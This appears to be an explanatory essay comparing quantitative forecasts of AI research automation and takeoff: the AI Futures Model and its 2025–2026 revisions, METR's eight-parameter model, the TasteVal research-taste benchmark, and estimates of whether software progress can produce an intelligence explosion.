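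In the third phase, the company no longer needs human researchers. Let m be the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. If only taste improves, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". The condition resembles the one for a software intelligence explosion, except that AI researchers become better instead of more numerous.

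With Lifland's median parameters in December, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would then take 1.2 times as long as the last (2^(β/m − 1)), so taste alone would not sustain acceleration. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they did so at least as fast as in the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*.

Superintelligence can also arrive without a taste-only singularity, because compute keeps growing. In Lifland's median simulation, getting from AC to superintelligence took five years. Some simulations went from SAR to superintelligence in a few months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalled until the company had more compute. Early ACs tended to lead to fast takeoffs, partly because the model's builders specified that rapid improvement in coding goes with rapid improvement in taste. Kokotajlo doubts that an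 earlier AC makes a fast takeoff more likely, since a later one would arrive in a world with far more chips.

Neither forecaster adopts the model's output unchanged. The model gives a 43% probability of going from AC to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mostly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines. Forecasting the later milestones also requires converting skill at AI research into skill at everything else, and the AI Futures Project describes its conversion as very rough.

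### Why coding automation moved back

The builders compared the new model with the old one using the old milestone, the superhuman coder, which has to be more efficient than an AC. With Lifland's median parameters, the time-horizon version of the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizon growth accelerated and in September 2028 if growth was exponential. The new model put it in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

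| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest item corrected two faults. The old model implicitly assumed that ideas never get harder to find (a β of zero in Jones's equation), so AI that doubled research effort would double the growth rate of efficiency forever. It also overestimated AI's contribution in the years before the superhuman coder. About half of that overestimate came from a bug and the rest from an optimistic choice of formula. This part of the code had implied research speeds for 2022–2024 that the June 2025 critic found implausible.

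Most of the delay therefore came from corrections to the model, while slower progress than expected in 80% time horizons contributed about 0.6 years.

The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028, both later than the simulations suggested. In December 2025, the new model gave a median of late 2030 for an AC with Lifland's parameters. Lifland moved this to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median for his parameters, late 2029, but widened the range, giving a 9% chance of an AC by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

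Several newspapers overstated how much the forecasters had changed their minds. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles with substantial errors, including one in the Guardian. Some compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one, and some mistook Lifland's default settings on the website for Kokotajlo's view.

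The dates soon moved forward again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's AC median had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives four main reasons:

- It switched to METR's revised task suite, *Time Horizon 1.1*.
- It added measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's present doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
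- Kokotajlo lowered the horizon that an AC needs from three years to one, after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do.

Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new pace. No measurement required this change, which reflects Kokotajlo's impression of a particular AI system. It shows how much the date depended on a threshold that nobody knew how to choose.

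### The shape of the horizon curve

The model's sensitivity to one parameter is a more serious weakness than the threshold. This parameter sets how much more or less effective compute each doubling of the horizon takes than the one before, and METR found that changing it could move the AC date from 2028 to 2049.

Simple arithmetic explains only part of this range. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 30 minutes and the first doubling takes 5.5 months. Lifland's threshold of 125 years is then 19 doublings away. These take 8.7 years if all are equally long and 4.0 years if each is 10% shorter than the last, a difference of less than five years. Most of the rest probably comes from compute. The model's horizon depends on effective compute, and compute is projected to grow more slowly in the 2030s, so each further doubling takes longer if the AC has not arrived by then. In one run on the project's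 website, where each doubling was only 1% easier than the last, the AC arrived in January 2040.

The same parameter affects takeoff speed. In another pair of runs, the time from AC to superintelligence was 2.7 years when each doubling was 10% easier than the last, and more than four years when all doublings were equally hard. Brendan Halstead, who also helped build the model, attributes the difference mainly to compute growing more slowly by the time a late takeoff begins.

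When Kokotajlo assumed an exponential trend in his own December forecast, the predicted date for the AC moved five years later, to 2034. If the horizon also kept doubling every four months, as it recently had, the date was 2030. A faster trend could therefore offset much of the delay if it lasted.

The model's developers expect the horizon's growth to accelerate mainly because they think the horizon must eventually become infinite. Kokotajlo leaned against treating the faster growth since 2024 as confirmation, because other benchmarks had also sped up, including some that nobody expects to accelerate in this way, and a temporary expansion of reinforcement learning could explain all of these speedups.

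Another objection, from one reader of the model, was that even if the horizon rises steeply at some level of ability, this is only a fact about how horizons relate to ability. It would not show that AI reaches that level sooner, or that it speeds up research more when it gets there. Lifland replied that an AI with a very long horizon is therefore likely to be an AC. His reply holds if horizons of years or decades mean what they appear to mean, but METR has no tasks of that length.

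By August the model's builders had themselves written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and people's strong disagreements about acceleration lead to vastly different dates.

### Coding uplift and revenue

Their preferred remedy was to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo had already said in December that it would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. The simplest version has three parameters:

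U(t) − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

U₀ is the present uplift and d is the time in which the gain, U − 1, doubles. The AC arrives when U reaches a chosen level. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is 2 today, that the gain doubles every five months, and that the AC arrives at an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Each of the other rows below changes one of these estimates.

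| Estimates | Doublings needed | AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 for an AC | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The choice of threshold matters far less than it did with horizons. A threshold of 32, the full model's median, delays the AC by only about four months. Present uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards, and the uplift of 4 is the average in an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026. Still, the dates in the table span less than three years.

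The doubling time has the weakest support. Lifland and colleagues started from Anthropic surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. They adjusted this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model for its date. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to other researchers. The two surveys are not closely comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. If staff overestimate their speed-up by a constant factor, the trend can still hold, but a growing bias would look like faster progress.

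The full model fits the automation curve to the present uplift and its growth rate instead of the horizon, then uses the fitted curve to calculate the effective compute needed for an AC. The gain in uplift also doubles faster as the AC approaches, because the curve crosses 100%.

In a third method, the AI Futures Project fits the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. The forecasters then guess how much revenue a company with an AC would have. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters combine the three methods and give uplift the most weight.

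| Forecaster | AC median before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | None published | None published | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These are the forecasters' own views after adjusting the model's results. Halstead, for instance, thought the model overconfident and cut its 70% probability of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. The August figures also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The group had not settled whether its earlier forecasts made this assumption. In November the AI Futures Project published another revision, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027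 After All".

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing uplift parameters. The methods also use the same projections of compute and staff. The remedy did stop the forecast from depending mainly on the curvature of a single trend, but it replaced a quantity that METR can measure with one that companies mostly estimate by asking their staff.

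### A measurement of research taste

Uplift helps estimate when the AC will arrive, but the length of takeoff depends more on how fast AI's research taste improves. The model's developers had estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it directly.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI coder, the same in every run, does the programming. Each run gets 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They count a model as having twice the research taste if it reaches the same score with half the compute.

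The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the human baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' scores on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since. Taste now doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 8 points under Kokotajlo's August parameters. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

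They call this a naive extrapolation, and there are good reasons for caution. The 95% interval for the new doubling rate runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes the value Kokotajlo already used. The acceleration also disappears when progress is measured by the quality of the final result instead of the compute needed to match an expert. Quality has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and the benchmark does not test the ability to choose which problems to work on.

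Taste also may not be a general ability that rises smoothly with effective compute. Another reader of the model argued that researchers acquire taste by running experiments, and that it goes out of date as the field advances. If so, a shortage of chips would limit taste as well as coding, and the model's fastest takeoffs would be less likely.

The model's developers had seen early results from this work before their August update, and Lifland slightly raised the estimated rate at which taste improves. The same update also slowed takeoff in the model by adding a simulation of the leading company's training run, because a better method helps only after someone has trained a model with it. The AI Futures Project found that this addition makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

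### How far the model is independent of AI 2027

The model's results contradicted the scenario's dates, so it was not merely a restatement of the scenario in equations. In December it gave only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive by the old time-horizon model's median date. It also gave less than a 50% chance of a takeoff as fast as the scenario's.

The model, however, allows little variation in the order of events. AI automates coding, then research taste, then everything else, as in AI 2027, and the equations contain no other route to superintelligence. Someone who thinks that AI must first learn from the wider economy, or that research taste is inseparable from coding, cannot express that view by changing a parameter. In December, Kokotajlo still expected "basically the same sequence of events described in AI 2027", perhaps a year or two slower and with a smaller lead for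 any one company. The model can't confirm that sequence, because its builders assumed the technical part and left out the politics.

The scenario also has a small direct influence on the forecast. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would put the AC in mid-2027. He moved his median one month earlier as a result.

Outsiders have so far checked parts of the model more than challenged its mechanism. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied a value for one parameter, and METR's simplified version keeps the central loop but drops the time horizon, research taste and full automation. The dates therefore deserve more weight than the plot as separate evidence.

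## An eight-parameter model of research automation

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, thought the AI Futures Model was very complex and that its dates depended too much on how the time-horizon trend curves. In February 2026 he published a simpler model in a research note for METR, after about 15 hours of work. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of AI research, but not takeoff, because it does not model research taste separately. It has only two equations and eight parameters, so a reader can trace how it reaches its date.

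### The two equations

The first equation gives the rate at which algorithmic efficiency, A, improves:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

This is Jones's equation with two inputs, human research labour (L) and compute (C). The share of research tasks that AI can do is f. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so L / (1 − f) is the human labour available for each of those. Kwa assumes that AI does its own tasks fast enough never to hold up the rest. The exponent α (alpha) measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and ζ (zeta) does the same for compute. As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

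The second equation gives the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × A))^v)

C × A is the effective compute of the best AI, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The automation velocity, v, sets how quickly gains in effective compute turn into automation. Its inverse, 1/v, is the automation slowness. The curve is S-shaped, so automation approaches 100% without reaching it. Kwa chose this curve partly because it is the simplest one between zero and one. The other reason is that once AI does more than half of the tasks, each gain in ability should remove a constant fraction of the remaining human work.

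The two equations form a loop, since better algorithms raise effective compute, which raises f and leaves more people for each remaining task.

| Parameter | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold per year |
| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026, f | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
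| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty of finding ideas, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% per year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold per year until 2029, then 2-fold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and asking around. David Rein, another METR researcher, would start the range for slowness at 2.1. Each simulation draws the uncertain values independently.

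### The arithmetic of partial automation

The term 1 / (1 − f) comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. If AI does 90% of the tasks in negligible time, people can put ten times as much work into the remaining 10%, and the whole job goes ten times as fast. The table uses a labour exponent of 0.2 and a slowness of 2.5, both within Kwa's ranges.

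| Tasks AI can do | Labour multiplied by | Research rate multiplied by | Effective compute needed, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 73% | 3.7 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 | 243 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 | 98,000 |

A hundredfold gain in labour makes research only about 2.5 times as fast, because the extra workers duplicate effort and share the same chips. Across Kwa's range for α, the speedup ranges from 1.6 to 5 times.

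The effective compute needed is far less certain. Efficiency would have to rise about 12-fold, with compute fixed, to take automation from 50% to 73%. Going from 50% to 99% takes less than a thousandfold increase at a slowness of 1.5, but a 240-million-fold increase at a slowness of 4.2.

These figures also show why the model has no software intelligence explosion. Suppose β is 0.6 and AI already does nearly all the tasks. Doubling efficiency then makes research about 6% faster through automation (2^(α × v)), while the growing difficulty of new ideas cuts the growth rate by 34%. For progress to accelerate with compute and staff fixed, α × v would have to exceed β. In Kwa's ranges, α × v is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so this never happens. The first version of the note said the model made accelerating growth impossible unless the inputs themselves accelerated. A day later, METR (2026)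 revised this to say that growth "happens to be subexponential" given certain parameter choices, which is more accurate because different values in the same equations would give an explosion.

### Three cautious assumptions and a generous one

The first version listed three deliberately cautious assumptions, including that the time horizon does not grow faster than exponentially and that AI never automates research completely. Kwa sets the present growth of efficiency directly, at fivefold per year, and so does not need a parameter for the curvature of the time-horizon trend.

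The third was that tasks can't substitute for one another, so extra code can't make up for a shortage of good experimental designs. Kwa (2026) published evidence against this in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers once spent half their time coding and the rest of their work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would free only the half they had spent on code. They could then do twice as much of their other work, and could use only twice as much code.

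An eightfold rise therefore requires some substitution. With an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have to be about 114 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures are 23 times and 17%. Kwa considers even these extreme and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

This inference assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Others at METR disagreed. One suggested that real output might have risen only about 2.5-fold, after allowing for wordier code and code of very little value. An elasticity of 0.3 would then require coding to be about five times as fast, which is easy to believe.

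If the elasticity between all research tasks were 0.5, 99% automation would multiply labour by 10,000 instead of 100, and research would be 6.3 times as fast instead of 2.5. But the same labour gain today would also imply that AI has automated less of the work so far. A gain of 1.6, near the middle of Kwa's range for January, corresponds to 37.5% automation without substitution and only 21% with it. Assuming no substitution therefore makes the forecast date less conservative than it might seem.

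The generous assumption is the Cobb-Douglas formula, which multiplies powers of labour and compute. Its elasticity is one, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips, unlike in the AI Futures Model. Kwa argues that an infinite workforce could do training runs by hand, and that in any case the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. One of the AI Futures Model's builders accepted the formula as a reasonable approximation for a model without full automation.

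A reader of the note replaced the formula with one that allows bottlenecks between labour and compute, which delayed the date by perhaps two years. The reader had expected a much larger effect because many economists consider such bottlenecks decisive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that weak links restrain explosive growth. Kwa thinks the disagreement with them depends on whether AI research is much easier to automate than work in the wider economy.

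### What drives the result

METR gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one part of the note and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times today's in most simulations, and algorithmic efficiency has risen at least a thousandfold.

Most of the growth in that output comes from compute, and surprisingly little comes from automation. Kwa projects that compute will grow roughly a thousandfold between 2026 and 2035. With ζ at 0.7 and α at 0.2, this multiplies research output by about 125. The larger staff adds a factor of 1.7, and the rise in automation from 37.5% to 99% adds a factor of 2.3. Together, these multiply output by about 490, well inside the reported range.

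The date is also close to an extrapolation of current growth. In January 2026, effective compute was growing about 13-fold per year, with efficiency growing fivefold and compute 2.6-fold. With a slowness of 2.5, moving from 37.5% to 99% automation requires a 350,000-fold increase in effective compute, which would take five years at that pace. That would put 99% automation around the start of 2031, or later if growth slows along the way.

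The reader who tested bottlenecks also switched off algorithmic progress by making new ideas impossibly hard to find. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045 through compute growth alone. The first equation therefore affects how soon AI does nearly all of the research, but the automation curve and the compute projection guarantee that it eventually will. The reader did not know how to judge whether the automation curve was plausible. Kwa agreed that its shape was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

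Kwa's sensitivity analysis fixes one parameter at a time and draws the others from their ranges. High β and high slowness delay the date most. Labour's share of the returns matters little because labour (through automation) and compute are both growing fast, so research speeds up regardless of which counts for more.

The slowness parameter is the most worth measuring. Kwa suggests measuring it by repeating uplift studies over time, giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones, and counting how many tasks AI takes over each year. The builder who accepted the Cobb-Douglas formula doubted that uplift data would give much narrower forecasts than time horizons do, at least until the data improved.

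### Superhuman researchers before 2036

Kwa concludes from this model and other variations on the AI Futures Model that "any reasonable timelines model" will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Hitting a wall means something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no breakthroughs in model design, and no new way for companies to turn spending into better AI.

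The sensitivity analysis doesn't fully support the note's conclusion that a date after 2036 would take both high slowness and high β. With β at 0.9, the median is still 2034. But slowness above 3.6 is enough to push the median to 2036 with ordinary values of β, and Kwa's range for slowness extends to 4.2.

The curve may also be wrong. Kwa positions it using guesses about how much AI could do in early 2026, when automation was between 25% and 50%, and then relies on the curve up to 99%. The last tasks could be harder than it implies. If slowness doubled from 2.5 to 5 once AI could do 90% of the work, the step from 90% to 99% would take 4.7 years instead of 2.3 at the growth rate of January 2026, and longer at the slower rates projected for the 2030s. Another reader noted that the model has no term for data, although researchers need examples of real tasks to train and test AI.

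The milestones also differ. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher could do without its human researchers, but in Kwa's model a company without people makes no progress, even at 99.9% automation. Reaching the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone therefore requires something the model leaves out.

The claim is reasonable as a statement about medians for models of this family, but too strong as a statement about probability. The AI Futures Model's builder found the simple model "implausibly confident" that 99% automation would come before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall view was much less certain than the model's output. Brendan Halstead's August forecast gave a 10% chance that even an Automated Coder would arrive after January 2050. The claim is also hard to refute, because its exception for a wall covers most of the ways the date could turn out late.

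### Agreement between related models

The note's first observation is that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". In December, that model's median for an Automated Coder was late 2030 with Eli Lifland's parameters, and Kwa's simpler version still gives a date in the early 2030s. A forecast of near-complete automation within about a decade therefore does not depend on the disputed parts that Kwa left out.

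The agreement between the two models is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Both use Jones's equation and an S-shaped automation curve that depends on effective compute. Kwa also took some parameter values from other timelines models and matched the compute projection after 2030 to the AI Futures Model's. The shared parts largely determine Kwa's date, so an error in them would move both forecasts in the same direction. The agreement has since weakened, because the AI Futures Project's forecasters had brought their dates forward by August, while Kwa's July note gave no new date.

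Kwa thinks the model probably can't be tested against earlier data, because AI automated so little research before 2025, but offered a rough check in reply to comments. If AI could do at most 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the S-curve rises fast enough to reach 99% in late 2031, provided effective compute keeps growing at the same rate. The 37.5% was based on an uplift of 1.6, which the AI Futures Project's website had listed by mistake instead of 1.8. With the correct figure, automation at the start of 2026 was 44%, and the curve reaches 99% in early 2030. Both uplift figures were guesses, and the small difference between them moves the date by almost two years.

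## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

The eight-parameter model never produces a software intelligence explosion with the parameter ranges Kwa chose. In another group of models, whether better software alone can keep progress accelerating depends mainly on whether r, the returns to software research, is above one.

### Fizzle or explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

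If each doubling requires only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half and each later one is shorter. The infinite series of doublings would end after eight months. In the long run, the fizzle corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the explosion to an r of about 1.7.

The table shows how long ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took one month.

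| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

The starting doubling time of one month is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that automated researchers equivalent to millions of excellent human ones might cut this to a month or two. The calculation also leaves out duplicated effort by setting λ to 1. If λ were 0.5, ten doublings at r = 3 would take 4.4 months.

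Progress could be fast for a while even without an explosion. At r = 0.7, software would still become about 30 times as efficient in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly equate this with the gain that better software, better hardware and higher spending now produce together in a year. This progress would come when AI could already do all AI research, so it could be disruptive even if it then fizzled out.

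An explosion must eventually end, because a fixed number of chips limits how capable software can become. As software approaches that limit, r falls towards zero. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability. They expect training the first fully automated researchers to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that software could still improve a lot.

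Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated an explosion from start to finish in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* The main inputs are the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the value of r. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. A year of progress here means the recent yearly gain from software and compute combined.

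### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r from past AI research, even though people did nearly all of it. If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Eth and Davidson found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year across algorithms of all kinds, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the US grew about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, which they advise taking "with an especially large grain of salt".

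Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out more careful methods. Where a detailed record exists, they fit a version of Jones's equation that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The chess program Stockfish has such a record from 2013 to 2024, including a jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. For most kinds of AI, researchers have only an average growth rate, so the estimate relies more on their prior assumptions.

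*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used this second approach for language models and computer vision, using the number of published papers as the research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compared those results with other published estimates and added an estimate for the efficiency of running AI models.

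| Source | Domain | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall | None | 1–4 |

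Most of the central estimates are above one, but nearly all the ranges include values above and below it. Only the language-model range is entirely above one. Chess has the best data on progress and the lowest estimate, but chess programs are the least similar to the systems that would automate research.

Eth and Davidson start from measurements like these and use judgment to set their range. They cite an earlier estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, and central estimates from 0.8 to 3.5 for chess and three other kinds of software. They then allow up to a factor of two for improvements made after training, such as better prompting, and plausibly another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Because many of the estimates are close to one, these allowances can determine whether r is above or below the threshold.

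The research input is hard to measure as well. A measure based on papers about language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. When a field is new, a narrow measure of input also tends to grow faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, so broadening the measure would usually raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's staff and compute as the research input. Efficiency grew about threefold a year. Dividing its growth rate by that of OpenAI's staff gives an r of 1.3. If compute counts for two thirds of the input and staff for one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from spending, r falls to 0.96. Whether r exceeds one here therefore depends on whether the input includes compute.

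If compute for experiments then stopped growing, the effective value of r would be even lower. Eth and Davidson reduce their range to roughly 0.5–2 for this reason. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a halt in compute growth could reduce r to a third of its value, which would put all their central estimates below one.

The data may not show that research input affects progress. Erdil and colleagues argue that any useful measure of input should at least explain progress better than a model in which input has no effect (λ = 0), and they report that often no available measure does. It is still reasonable to think that research causes progress, but the historical record is weak evidence of how much progress more research would bring.

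### How fast efficiency grows

Progress in efficiency, like research input, is hard to measure. Published estimates for recent AI software range from about 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, with one far lower. Eth and Davidson report the tenfold figure in the table, and Tadepalli collected the rest.

| What got cheaper | Gain per year | 90% or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
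| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Running open-weight models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Running language models of equal performance, since late 2021 | 10-fold | None given |
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | None given |

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The tenfold figure is an informal estimate from prices, so it includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The 3.2-fold figure also comes from prices but excludes the effect of hardware. Raw prices for a fixed level of ability have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Companies can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, which lowers the price of using it without any new idea.

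The lowest figure comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from other changes over 11 years. If most progress has depended on ever larger training runs, it might slow sharply once compute stops growing. Eth and Davidson similarly worry that researchers may have been picking the easy gains at each new scale.

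These differences change r a great deal. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. With that input, efficiency growth of 1.09-fold a year gives an r of 0.1, 2.7-fold gives 1.15 and tenfold gives 2.7. The result also depends on which staff are counted. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing Tadepalli's central efficiency figure by that rate would put r above 4.

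### Two conditions for an explosion

The estimates so far all treat research labour as a single quantity, which means enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

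share of tasks only people can do = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

When A rises by 1%, the human-only share shrinks by μ% and efficiency rises by η%. The level of technology itself follows Jones's equation, with the combined work of people and AI as the research input. An explosion requires both

λ × η > β

and

λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which the model keeps below one.

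To see why both are necessary, suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, and AI can do half the tasks, the company could do the work of at most about 590 researchers, even with unlimited chips, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, this limit would rise to about 37,000. But the company has only 1,100 researchers' worth of labour in total, and automating more tasks spreads the same chips over more work, so it would need more chips to approach that limit.

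More efficient AI supplies the missing labour, and more capable AI keeps human work from slowing progress. Whichever of efficiency and capability improves more slowly determines whether progress can keep accelerating. Kwa's model has no equivalent of the efficiency condition because it assumes that AI always does its share of the tasks fast enough.

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" in an unusual sense that includes the quality of the work. AI that writes better code with the same compute counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity can replace each other within a single task. AI counts as more capable only when it can do a new task.

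### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that, like r, must exceed one. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. The central estimates of these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year, which gives a return of 1.07. Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

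The 0.92 is a weighted average of four of the figures in the efficiency table, leaving out the informal tenfold one. The figure for running open-weight models counts for half, and the other three count for a sixth each. Although the very low estimate of 1.09-fold a year counts for only a sixth, leaving it out would raise the efficiency return from 1.07 to about 1.26.

The capability return is harder to calculate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, in four steps:

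1. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Better software accounts for 46% of that growth, and more compute for the rest.
3. Each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
4. The resulting rate of automation, divided by the growth of research staff and by 1 − σ, gives a capability return of 3.45.

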